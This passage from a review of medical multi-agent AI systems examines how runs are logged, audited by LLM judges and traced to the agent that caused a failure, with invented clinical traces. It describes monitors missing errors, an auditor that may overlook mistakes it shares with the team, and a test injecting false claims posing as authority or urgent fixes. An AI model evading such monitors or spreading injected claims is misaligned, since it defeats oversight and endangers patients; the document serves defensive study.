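| Vote before the exchange | Delay until the clotting test is back (event 3) |
| Vote after the exchange | Approve |
| Human edit | 11:05: surgeon changes "approve" to "delay"; reason: patient takes warfarin |
| Outcome | Added at 14:20: clotting test shows a high risk of bleeding |

The anaesthetic agent took the clotting risk into account in its first vote, but its second input contains no medication list. The output alone, without this record, suggests that the agent overlooked the warfarin. The next place to look is event 7, where the coordinator apparently left the drug out. The agent still erred by treating the missing information as evidence that the patient takes no blood thinner.

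### How much the inputs help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a complete trace helps. The study collected 220 failed runs from three non-medical systems working on general research questions and software repairs. One system assembles a team for each task, another has a coordinator with a fixed set of specialists, and the third is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. A program placed between the agents and the language model saved every request and reply without changing the agents.

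Three developers then read each run and named the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. They did not always agree at first, even though they could see all the information. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

In the main experiment, an automated investigator running on GPT-4o received either the whole trace or a reduced version. The table shows how often it named the same component and step as the developers did. "Setup" means the list of agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design.

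| What the investigator received | Right component (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No setup | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |

The paper reports a 76% gain in finding the step, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. That is a large gain from better records alone, but the investigator still named the wrong step in 70% of the runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better with either kind of trace.

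Recording each agent's inputs helps because a list of outputs shows only their order, not which earlier messages an agent received. Without the inputs, a reader cannot tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older benchmark that saved only outputs. The setup was almost as useful as the inputs for identifying the component responsible for a failure, which is a good reason to keep every version of the role prompts and a description of who receives whose messages.

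Two further results are discouraging for medicine. The investigator found the right step in 30% of runs when it had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests, as it normally did, and in 26% without them. Hospitals often lack such information because they have to investigate before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. In the system with a fixed set of specialists, the investigator also located only 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% of those in the last third, and a misread scan is usually an early error. The other two systems showed no such pattern, so it may depend on how the team works.

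### A graph of claims

A complete trace still gives the investigator a lot of text to read. Attaching a source to each claim can make it easier to check. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, do this in Healink, a multi-agent system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. Healink links its advice to the patient's prescriptions and to medical guidelines, so a doctor can check whether the source supports the advice. But a citation does not prove that the source influenced the answer, as Bao and colleagues point out about a similar system.

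In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues also record how claims depend on one another. Each point in their *lineage graph* is a claim, labelled with its source and time, and each line shows that one claim supports or contradicts another. A program that relays messages between the agents builds the graph as the messages pass through. It splits each message into the smallest statements that can be checked separately, then compares each one with those already confirmed.

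Suppose the graph holds two confirmed claims: the patient takes warfarin, and surgery must wait for a clotting test. A surgical agent writes, "The patient is on warfarin. The CT shows no bleeding. We can operate today." The first statement follows from a confirmed claim, so the program marks it green and confirms it. The second neither follows from a confirmed claim nor contradicts one, so the program marks it yellow. The third contradicts a confirmed claim, so the program marks it red, blocks the whole message, and returns it to the surgical agent with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.

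The system has three modes for yellow statements. The mode that uses the least computation forwards them with a warning and records them as unverified. The balanced mode checks them only if they come from an influential agent, such as a coordinator, and the strict mode checks them all. To check a statement, the program searches a knowledge base and uses a language model to assess the results. If the model rates the statement as true, the program adds it to the confirmed claims.

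Xie and colleagues tested this on data analysis, calculation and general-knowledge tasks, inserting one false claim into each run. Some claims falsely cited an authority, such as company policy, or were presented as urgent security fixes. The final product was free of the false claim in 89% of runs in the least resource-intensive mode, 93% in the balanced mode and 94% in the strict mode. When each agent was instead asked to review its own message, the figure was 32%.

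The method's success rate of at least 89%, given in the paper's summary, is an average for the cheapest mode over nine combinations of software framework and attack, the lowest of which was 58.3%. Three of the combinations used plainly worded false claims, which rarely reached the final product even without protection. The other six average about 86%. In a further test with parts of the method removed, a version that labelled false claims but did not block them kept only 3.1% of runs free of them, compared with 2.2% without any protection. Detecting an error in a log therefore does little for the patient unless a person or program acts on it.

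The protection takes a lot of computation and time. Each clean and usable result took about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds in the mode that used the fewest tokens, and 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds in the strict mode. In the test that removed parts of the method, unprotected runs averaged about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. A tumour board that meets once a week could tolerate the delay more easily than an emergency department.

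An investigator can avoid the delay by building the graph afterwards. The same program can replay the messages in an old log, split them into claims and reconstruct the links, even if the original system had no such protection. The investigator could then follow a false claim back to the first agent that stated it. Xie and colleagues describe this use but evaluated only the live version, so it is unknown how often the reconstructed graph would lead to the right agent. Tracing an omission also depends on whether the old log contains the agents' inputs, because an omission leaves no false claim in the graph to follow.

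The design has another weakness, which matters more in medicine than in the tasks tested. Once the program confirms a claim, it checks later claims against that one. If it wrongly confirms "the CT shows no bleeding" and a second radiology agent then correctly reports bleeding, the program will mark the correct report red and send it back for rewriting. A knowledge base can help check whether warfarin thins the blood, but it can't confirm what one patient's scan shows. A medical version would need to treat findings as provisional until someone has looked at the original image, and to withdraw every claim based on a finding that turns out to be wrong. The links in the graph would at least show which claims those are.

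### Formats for clinical records

Hospitals and software companies already have several formats that could hold parts of such a log. The health data standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging patient records. FHIR includes *Provenance* records for where a piece of clinical information came from and *AuditEvent* records for who did what with the data. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing what software does, has conventions for generative AI that set common names for details such as the model and its settings. MedLog and Decision2Care (the system of Bao and colleagues) are research proposals for medical AI.

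| Format | One record covers | Exact input to the model | Links between steps | Patient's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLog | One model call | Yes, or a reference to it | A run and one parent event | Yes, added later |
| FHIR Provenance | The origin of an item in the patient record | Only by reference | The items it came from | No |
| FHIR AuditEvent | One action, such as opening a record | No | The data involved | No |
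| OpenTelemetry | One operation, such as a model or tool call | Optional | A parent, plus links to other operations | No |
| Decision2Care | One decision by a single agent | Yes | The order of decisions | No |

MedLog comes closest to the entry in the invented example. Its records have nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. A program sends the first part of the record when the model starts, so even a failed call is recorded. It adds outcomes or a clinician's comments when they arrive. The internal artifacts field can hold discussions between agents, but it is optional, so a hospital could follow the protocol fully without recording how its simulated team reached agreement.

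MedLog's links between events also don't fully fit the way a team works. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)* gives each event its own identifier, the run's identifier, and at most one parent, the earlier event it expands on. A MedAgents report draws on up to seven analyses, so a developer would have to list them all among the report's inputs. Otherwise, the record would link the report to at most one of them.

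The four MedLog pilots show that hospitals can log at scale. The largest, in New York, produced 2.9 million records about 791,319 patients in eight months. Its model predicted who would miss an appointment. The models in the other three warned of deterioration in intensive care, followed tetanus patients through a wearable sensor, and wrote the sepsis reports. None of the pilots logged a team of agents discussing a case, so they don't show whether the format captures enough of a discussion to find an error in it.

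OpenTelemetry describes the links in a team better, because one operation can point to several others. However, its conventions make recording the text of prompts and replies optional, since that text may be sensitive. A developer who keeps the default settings may record precisely when each agent ran and how many tokens it used, but not the inputs that helped so much in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The FHIR records can show which recommendation entered the patient's record and which clinician changed it afterwards.

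Decision2Care instead changes the agent so that there is less free text to interpret. At each step, a model gives a probability for every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses or the tests still available, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The log records the question, the patient information used, all the probabilities and the rule. One patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder surgery. From the history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to a clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can therefore see which result corrected the diagnosis.

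On 546 emergency admissions, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time, while three versions of a conventional language-model agent scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. Decision2Care took about 2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for the others, so it is practical to remove one result and rerun the case. Bao and colleagues traced each of the system's four high-confidence errors to a single imaging report. However, the agent can choose only from the options it is given, and its probabilities show that a result mattered but not why. It also works alone. A team of such agents would have clearer votes, but if they exchanged arguments in ordinary language, those messages would still need a full trace.

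### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses it. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A simulated team that supports diagnosis in a hospital would normally count as high-risk, because it would be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. But the Act does not specify what a medical log must contain. It doesn't mention agents' inputs, their messages to one another or their votes, so a provider might comply while recording much less than an investigator needs.

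These duties do not apply yet because an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems that fall under EU product law. These include medical devices, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *One tool, many rulebooks*. Emergency triage systems belong to another category, and the duties apply to them from 2 December 2027.

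The amendment may also change the duties themselves. Recital 5 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says the European Commission can limit a requirement of the Act where the law for a type of product already gives equivalent protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt rules for such limits. The duties for medical devices begin the same day, so developers may have little time to adapt their logs.

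In the United States, statutes and regulations require the maker of a medical device to keep records of complaints, investigate possible failures, and report deaths and serious injuries to which the device may have contributed. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a simulated team that reads X-rays would not qualify. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on devices that use AI, which also recommended plans for monitoring their performance after release, but FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

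None of these US rules requires a hospital to save what each agent received. The condition about independent review concerns what the doctor can understand when using the software, and a plausible summary that left out an objection might still seem to meet it. Noori and colleagues cite the FDA's own statement that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative AI as a reason to monitor such systems systematically.

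### Privacy and storage

Recording the exact input makes an error traceable, but that input is often the patient's history, so a full log is in effect a second copy of the medical record. It may also reveal how individual clinicians work. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally limits the use of patient data to the minimum necessary, and European law sets similar limits.

MLflow's *Prove HIPAA AI Logging Works*, a guide from a software project, recommends saving a *hash* of the prompt instead of the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. The hash can prove that a saved text is the one the agent received, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. Nobody could have learned from hashes alone that the anaesthetic agent's input lacked a medication list. The hash is useful if the hospital also keeps the original prompt under stricter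 access controls.

MedLog allows a similar compromise, in which the log refers to data in the patient record instead of copying them. The reference must point to the version that existed at the time. If a laboratory later corrects a potassium result from 6.1 to 4.1 and the log points to the current value, an agent that responded properly to 6.1 will appear to have misread the result.

A log must also be protected from later changes, because the people who run a system may have an interest in the outcome of an investigation. Xie and colleagues' review of ethical issues in medical multi-agent systems lists cryptographically secured logs among the remedies in the literature. In MedLog, programs send their entries through a channel that accepts only new ones.

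The text in a log takes little storage. The team process that Bokov and colleagues tested used up to 133,000 tokens per case on average, or about half a megabyte of text. Scans take far more space, but the hospital already stores them, so the log needs only a reference to them. For systems that run constantly, Noori and colleagues suggest recording full traces during pilots and after major updates, and then recording a random sample or traces triggered by signs of risk.

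If disagreement among the agents is the only trigger for saving a full trace, the system will discard the traces of cases in which they were unanimously wrong, where the final report gives an investigator the least evidence. Saving a random sample would preserve some of these traces. Retention periods can also be too short. A hospital that deletes its logs after the European minimum of six months will have none to examine if a tumour that the team dismissed as harmless proves harmful two years later.

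## Automated auditors that check the discussion

Zhu and colleagues had 14,400 cases to examine, far too many for clinicians, so they had a language model read and label the logs. The accuracy of their reported failure rates depends on how accurately the model labeled the cases.

### Ten types of failure

To list what can go wrong, the researchers first ran the six systems on the six datasets, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the text questions and Gemini-3-Flash for the image questions. This produced 3,600 logs. They took 720 of these, twenty for each pairing of system and dataset, for *open coding*, which means labelling problems without categories chosen in advance. GPT-5.2 read each log first, along with the question, the correct answer, the team's answer and a summary of how the system was meant to work. For each problem, it returned a short label, a reason and a quotation from the log. Two experts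 with experience in both medicine and AI then merged the labels into ten types.

| Stage | Failure | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Input misread | An agent reports something that the record or image contradicts |
| Reading the case | Input ignored | An agent answers from general knowledge or evades the question |
| Discussion | Wrong specialists | A role lacks the expertise for the disease or the type of image |
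| Discussion | Generic specialist text | A reply contains nothing a non-specialist could not have written, or refuses the task |
| Discussion | Repetition | A reply adds no new evidence or criticism |
| Discussion | Unresolved conflict | An agent passes over a factual contradiction between earlier statements |
| Decision | Minority suppression | The decision follows a wrong majority over a correct minority |
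| Decision | Authority bias | The decision accepts a claim because of its author's role, its length or its jargon |
| Decision | Contradiction neglect | The decision declares agreement although the reasons are incompatible |
| Decision | Self-contradiction | The coordinator reverses its earlier conclusion without new information |

Two experts separately annotated 360 further logs to test the list, and neither found a failure outside it. Their agreement averaged 0.76 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect), ranging from 0.65 for authority bias to 0.88 for generic specialist text and minority suppression. The paper's supplement gives the 0.76 average for 330 of the logs.

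This is better evidence that the definitions are clear than that the list is complete. The experts worked from ten ready-made boxes and a free-text field, and the boxes may have drawn their attention to the failures already listed. All the logs came from the same six systems, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that systems which retrieve documents, use tools or order tests may fail in other ways.

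### What a probe reads and returns

A *probe* is a question that the auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, answers at a fixed point in a run. Each of the ten failure types has its own prompt, and the auditor acts as a medical consultant auditing the team. To check for a misreading, it receives the original case, including any image, and the output of one agent. For most failures in the discussion or the decision, it also receives the history up to that step, including the earlier opinions, reviews and summaries. It returns a short explanation and either 1 for a failure or 0 for none.

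One MedXpertQA question asked how to describe an asymmetry of the skull. Two agents in ColaCare took a sign on the right side to mean that the sphenoid, a bone at the base of the skull, had rotated to the right, while a third took it to mean rotation to the left. All three chose option F, but the correct answer was A. One agent wrote in its review that all the analyses consistently supported F. The auditor compared this review with the discussion history and flagged an unresolved conflict, because the two readings cannot both be true and the review mentioned only one. In another case, three ReConcile agents agreed that a small yellow lump on the cervix was a harmless cyst, and the auditor returned 0 because the discussion history contained no contradiction.

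No agent receives the auditor's answer, so the system runs as it would without the auditor, and the measured rates describe the original system. If the ColaCare agents had learned of the contradiction, they might have resolved it, and the researchers would have measured a supervised system instead. For the same reason, a mistake by the auditor cannot spread through the team.

Where the probes are placed depends on the system. ReConcile, for example, decides by counting votes, so there is no written decision to check for authority bias.

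The auditor can judge only what the agents wrote. Under its prompt for authority bias, it flags a coordinator that accepts a radiology agent's description of an image without showing that it has inspected the image itself. The auditor would therefore flag a coordinator that checked the image but did not mention it, and might pass one that wrote "I have reviewed the image" without using it.

### Testing the labels against clinicians

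For each type of failure, Zhu and colleagues drew 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had labelled clean, making 400 in all. Three clinicians from a group of six judged each step, and the majority decided. The clinicians knew the correct answer to the medical question but not the auditor's label.

On average across the ten types, the auditor flagged 96.5% of the steps that the clinicians considered failures (its *sensitivity*) and labelled as clean 80.8% of the steps that they considered sound (its *specificity*). Its average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that were right, was 0.845.

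| Failure | Flags confirmed (of 20) | Clean labels overturned (of 20) | Agreement among clinicians (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input misread | 13 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Input ignored | 17 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Wrong specialists | 19 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Generic specialist text | 12 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Repetition | 17 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Unresolved conflict | 14 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minority suppression | 14 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Authority bias | 13 | 0 | 0.48 |
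| Contradiction neglect | 17 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Self-contradiction | 16 | 1 | 0.61 |
| All | 152 of 200 | 6 of 200 | 0.63 (average) |

The clinicians confirmed 76% of the flags and overturned 3% of the clean labels. About one flag in four was therefore a false alarm.

The auditor scored worst on misread input (F1 0.743) and generic specialist text (0.750). The clinicians agreed more than average on both types of error (0.72 and 0.71, against 0.63), although the paper attributes the low scores to ambiguous cases and cites lower clinician agreement. It seems more likely that the auditor is too strict about both types.

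The clinicians disagreed most about minority suppression, authority bias and contradiction neglect, which all concern how the team reached its decision. A two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one, so the auditor's good result on contradiction neglect (17 flags confirmed) depends on judgements the clinicians often disagreed about.

Minority suppression is also harder for the auditor to label than for the clinicians. The auditor has to determine which side was medically right, but its prompt lists the question, the image and the history as inputs, not the correct answer. Gemini-3-Flash alone answered 66% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly. On questions that hard, a wrong label may come from a gap in medical knowledge even if the auditor has followed the discussion perfectly.

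False alarms also add up across the checks in a case. The auditor checked for generic specialist text about 5.5 times per case on average, and the clinicians rejected 8 of its 20 flags (40%). The reported share of cases with this failure is therefore probably too high, but reducing it by 40% would not correct it, because a case with several flags still counts if one of them is right.

### How many failures the auditor misses

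The auditor's sensitivity of 0.965 may overstate the share of failures it catches in the full runs. Half of the steps in the sample carried a flag, whereas in the full runs most types of failure were much rarer and clean labels far outnumbered flags. Even a small error rate among so many clean labels can mean a large number of missed failures.

Suppose the auditor flags a failure in 5% of steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 50 and labels 950 clean. If the pooled validation results apply, 38 of the flags are correct, and about 29 of the steps labeled clean (3%) are failures that the auditor missed. The auditor has then found 38 of about 67 real failures, or 57%.

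Medical statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. A standard correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes to Begg and Greenes, applies the proportions found among people who had the definitive test to those who did not. The calculation for the auditor does the same with its labels.

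The auditor's own flag rates confirm that the published specificity cannot hold for the full runs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relation between the share of steps flagged, p, and the true share of failures, θ:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the failures the auditor finds, and the second is its false alarms. In the validation sample, its specificity for minority suppression was 0.769. If that held in general, the auditor would flag 23% of the steps without this failure, and so at least 23% of all steps. It flagged only 4.67%. Solving the equation for θ with these numbers gives a true rate of minus 24%, which is impossible. The real specificity must be much higher, and the real sensitivity may be much lower. In the 1,000-step example, they are 98.7% and 57%.

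In that example, a quarter of the flags are wrong even at a specificity of 98.7%, because there are so many sound steps to misjudge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same effect in models that flag content for breaking a platform's rules. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate causes most of the error in the measured total.

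The figure of 57% is only an illustration, since it depends on six overturned labels. With so few, the true error rate among clean labels could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the auditor would find between about 80% and 40% of the failures. Pooling also mixes types that behave very differently:

- For misread input, the auditor flagged about 10% of its checks, and the clinicians overturned 2 of 20 clean labels. On those numbers it finds only 43% of misreadings, and the true rate is nearer 16%.
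- For repetition, which it flagged in most checks, it finds about 98%.
- For minority suppression, the clinicians overturned none of the 20 clean labels, so it may have missed nothing. But if 14% of all clean labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. In that case the auditor would find only a fifth of the failures.

A better formula cannot make up for the small sample. The simulation study on verification bias concluded that statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as there are here. Clinicians would have to check several hundred more clean labels, especially for the rare failures.

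In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judged agents that handle transactions for customers and caught about a fifth of the known patterns of error. If such a judge never raised a false alarm, a reported failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 50%. The paper offers this as a rough illustration, because it measured how many patterns the judge caught, not how many individual turns. It concludes more firmly that a flag rate near zero is very weak evidence of the true rate. A hospital should therefore not treat an auditor's report of no errors as evidence that the discussion was sound.

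### When the auditor and the team share a model

Gemini-3-Flash, the auditor, also ran the agents in a quarter of the 14,400 cases. If it misreads an X-ray when acting as an agent, it may misread it the same way when auditing and accept the false description.

The results on VQA-RAD, the radiology set with the most misreadings, raise some concern that the auditor overlooks mistakes it would make itself. In the five systems where the auditor examined every case, teams running on Gemini-3-Flash answered 378 of 500 questions correctly, and teams running on GLM-4.6V answered 369. Yet the auditor found a misreading in only 72 of the Gemini cases, compared with 217 of the GLM cases. This gap could also arise if GLM-4.6V makes more mistakes of description that leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. The published validation does not separate the teams by model, so it cannot distinguish between these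 explanations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse one set of measured error rates for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. Running a second auditor from another developer on a sample of the same cases would be a fairly cheap way to test that assumption.

### From a label to a cause

A label describes what went wrong at a step but does not show that the failure made the final answer wrong. For example, *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can go through different medical concepts on the same case and still reach the same diagnosis. Only minority suppression always comes with a wrong decision, because the prompt restricts that label to cases where the decision was wrong. For the other types, someone has to check whether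 the answer would have changed without the failure.

The cases also limit how far the audit's results apply to clinical work, because every question had fixed options and one correct answer. In a real consultation, test results arrive over several days, the patient has preferences, and two treatment plans may both be reasonable. Both clinicians and the auditor would then find it much harder to decide whether a minority was "correct".

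### Checkers that change the text

Several other medical systems act on the errors they find. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks clinical notes instead of team discussions. Two agents separately judge whether a note contains an error. If they disagree, a third agent decides after receiving each agent's explanation and confidence score. The same arrangement then identifies the sentence containing the error, and a final agent rewrites it.

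On MEDEC, a public set of notes, the best version of the system correctly judged whether there was an error in 77.0% of cases and located it in 71.6%. The same model working alone scored 69.6% and 31.8%. The large gain in locating errors is encouraging, since finding the error is much of the work of checking a long transcript. However, the third agent takes part only when the first two disagree, so it never reviews an error that both overlook.

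Ma and colleagues also introduced a score for corrections that gives extra weight to key clinical terms. Without that weighting, if a note should name the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni* as the suspected cause of a patient's symptoms and the system writes "hepatitis A", the error counts for little because most of the sentence still matches the reference. The system's corrections scored 0.554 on this measure, compared with 0.219 for the model alone.

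Checking a note is easier in one respect than auditing a discussion, because the error is in the note's text. An auditor can find an unresolved conflict only by comparing messages, as when a reviewer calls three analyses consistent even though two of them contradict each other.

*VentAgent* (2026) puts an audit agent inside a system that recommends ventilator settings for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The agent compares the system's account of the patient with the vital signs, checks that the recommended action follows from that account, and looks for missing safety limits. If it finds a fault, it writes a corrected output.

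In the question-answering system in *Trust but Verify* (2026), one agent uses web searches to challenge another agent's answer. The same model plays all five roles, so the challenger may share the mistakes of the agent it is checking. A first agent decides whether each query is medical, and only medical queries are audited. If that agent misclassified a question about a drug as non-medical, the answer would not be audited.

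False alarms matter more when the checker can rewrite the text. The auditor of Zhu and colleagues only observes, so each false alarm takes up some of a reader's time. If it could rewrite the text and its measured error rate stayed the same, about a quarter of its interventions would change something that clinicians considered sound. A checker that intervenes should at least save the original wording in the log, so that an investigator can tell the team's errors from the checker's.

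After each action, Bao and colleagues can query Decision2Care, the single agent that records probabilities, for the probability of every diagnosis on its list without affecting the rest of the work-up. One patient with multiple sclerosis had a severe headache, and the system at first gave bleeding around the brain a probability of 0.79. After a normal head scan, bleeding was no longer the leading diagnosis. An MRI scan then lowered the probability of meningitis from 0.43 to 0.12, before the spinal fluid results raised it to 0.76. Meningitis was the correct diagnosis, and a reviewer can see from these numbers that the system would probably have missed it if it had stopped after the MRI.

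A hospital can also use the numbers to choose which cases to review. In the 49.3% of admissions where Decision2Care was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time, so reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

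## Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

An auditor may label many steps in a failed run as faulty, but to repair the team, a developer needs to know which one caused the failure. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying that step and the agent responsible for it. Researchers have developed its methods on web research, software repair, travel planning and similar work, so nearly all the evidence comes from outside medicine.

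### Two definitions of the decisive step

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the usual definition. A run is a trace τ of steps x₁ to x_L, and each step xᵢ consists of an agent aᵢ and what it produced. The outcome Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now suppose someone corrects step i and lets the later steps unfold from there, which gives a new trace τ⁽ⁱ⁾. Step i is a decisive error if the new run succeeds. Several steps may pass this test, so the target is the earliest:

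i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, defines the responsible agent as the one that acted at step i*. Most later work uses this benchmark.

Chen and colleagues, whose experiment compared complete traces with partial ones, use a different target. For them, the failure step is the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation of the first t steps fails }

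A mistake does not meet this condition while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the mistake, the failure step is the step where the agent missed it.

The definitions can lead to different answers, as this invented trace shows. A man has sudden chest pain, and his CT report describes a tear in the aorta. The team wrongly diagnoses a heart attack and recommends heparin, a blood thinner that could kill him.

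| Step | Agent | What it receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pharmacy | Medication list | "He uses his asthma inhaler once a day." (The list says twice.) |
| 2 | Radiology | CT report | "The aorta is intact." (The report describes a tear.) |
| 3 | Cardiology | Heart tracing, step 2 | "With the aorta intact, this is a heart attack. Give heparin." |
| 4 | Checking agent | CT report, steps 2 and 3 | "The findings match the record. Heparin plan approved." |
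| 5 | Coordinator | Step 4 | "Heart attack. Give heparin." |

Correcting step 1 would not prevent the failure. Correcting step 2 would add the tear to the cardiology agent's input, and the plan would presumably no longer include heparin. Correcting step 3, 4 or 5 would also prevent the failure, but step 2 comes first, so the radiology agent is responsible under the usual definition.

The run was still recoverable after step 3 by Chen and colleagues' definition, because the checking agent had the CT report and was supposed to compare the findings with it. None of the agents remaining after step 4 had the report, so step 4 is the failure step and the checking agent is responsible.

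A developer could use either answer, one to improve how CT reports are read and the other to improve checking. But a method that correctly finds the origin of the false claim would score zero on this trace under the other definition, so scores from benchmarks with different definitions are not comparable.

Each definition also leaves room for judgement. Taken literally, the condition that "every feasible continuation" fails is almost never met before the last step, because a language model's output varies and a later agent might still happen to notice the problem. Chen and colleagues limit this by asking which agent had the duty to notice it. The usual definition does not specify what a correction may contain. The cardiology agent reasoned sensibly from a false statement, so correcting step 3 would mean giving it knowledge it did not have.

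*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) settles such cases with a rule for handoffs. If an instruction already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out, the target is the instruction. The recipient's step is the target only if it introduces a decisive error of its own.

### When two errors are each enough

Single-step definitions work badly when a run has two sufficient causes, as with the patient whose failing kidneys called for a lower dose. Suppose the trace again has five steps:

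1. An infectious disease agent chooses the right antibiotic.
2. The nephrology agent misreads the kidney test as normal.
3. The pharmacy agent quotes an old guideline that gives everyone the full dose.
4. The coordinator orders the full dose.
5. A nursing agent schedules it.

Correcting either mistake alone leaves the full dose in place, so neither is decisive under the usual definition. The decisive step is then the coordinator's order, although that order followed from everything the coordinator had received. If a correction may use only what the agent had in its input, no step is decisive.

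The inevitability definition does identify a mistake, but which one depends on the order in which the agents wrote. If nobody rechecks the kidney test, the full dose becomes certain once the nephrology agent misreads it, whatever guideline the pharmacy agent quotes next. If the pharmacy agent had written first, the definition would have identified the pharmacy agent's mistake instead. A developer would learn most from a list of both mistakes, but these definitions allow only one step.

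### Reading the log whole or in parts

Who&When introduced three simple ways to search a log with a language model. In *all-at-once*, the model receives the whole log and selects the agent and step responsible for the failure. In *step-by-step*, the model receives one step at a time, and the search stops at the first step it labels as the mistake. In *binary search*, the model selects the half of the log that it finds more likely to contain the mistake, then repeats this on the selected half until one step is left.

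On the chest-pain trace, the step-by-step method could easily stop at step 1, because the pharmacy agent did get the inhaler wrong and a model that has not yet read as far as the diagnosis cannot tell that this error is harmless. Binary search needs only about seven questions for a log of 128 steps, but if the model first chooses the half with the mistaken approval, it can never return to step 2. A model that reads the whole log at once avoids these problems but may choose step 5, where the wrong diagnosis is most visible.

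Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o complete traces and the correct answer. It found the step that caused the failure in 28% of runs when it read the whole log, 17% when it went step by step, and 13% when it used binary search.

### Tracing a graph backwards

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, turns the log into a graph in which each point is an action. Arrows connect consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to their recipients, and data to the steps that used them. The algorithm then works backwards from the step where the failure appears. On the chest-pain trace, it proceeds as follows:

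1. It starts a list of candidates with step 5, the wrong diagnosis.
2. It adds the step whose output step 5 used, which is step 4.
3. It adds the steps that step 4 used, which are steps 2 and 3.
4. It looks for anything that steps 2 and 3 used. Step 3 used step 2, which is already on the list, and step 2 used only the CT report, so the search ends.

The search excludes the inhaler error because no later step used it. Four candidates remain, and choosing among them is harder. AgentTrace scores each candidate, giving a weight of 0.70 to the step's position in the run, 0.20 to the pattern of arrows around it, and a combined 0.10 to its wording, the agent's role and any stated confidence. This takes about a tenth of a second and needs no language model, but the score hardly reflects whether a statement is true.

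*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIEF, which uses a language model to judge the content as well. CHIEF first divides the run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. For each subtask, the model writes a standard consisting of the goal, the preconditions, the key evidence and the criteria for success. CHIEF then works backwards through the subtasks. In each one that fails its standard, it looks for the agents and steps that departed from that standard.

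The last stage separates original errors from their consequences. For each suspect step, CHIEF checks whether an earlier mistake explains the error. The coordinator's diagnosis follows from the approved plan, and the plan follows from the claim that the aorta is intact. The radiology agent wrote that false claim after receiving a correct report, so CHIEF would identify step 2 as the origin. It would rule out step 2 if a later step had corrected the error, but none did.

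This search passes over the checking agent because the false claim did not start there. A developer who wants to know which safeguard failed would need a different stopping rule. The standards are also a weak point when used in medicine, because a model writes them. If the model's standard for reading the CT report did not mention the aorta, step 2 would pass.

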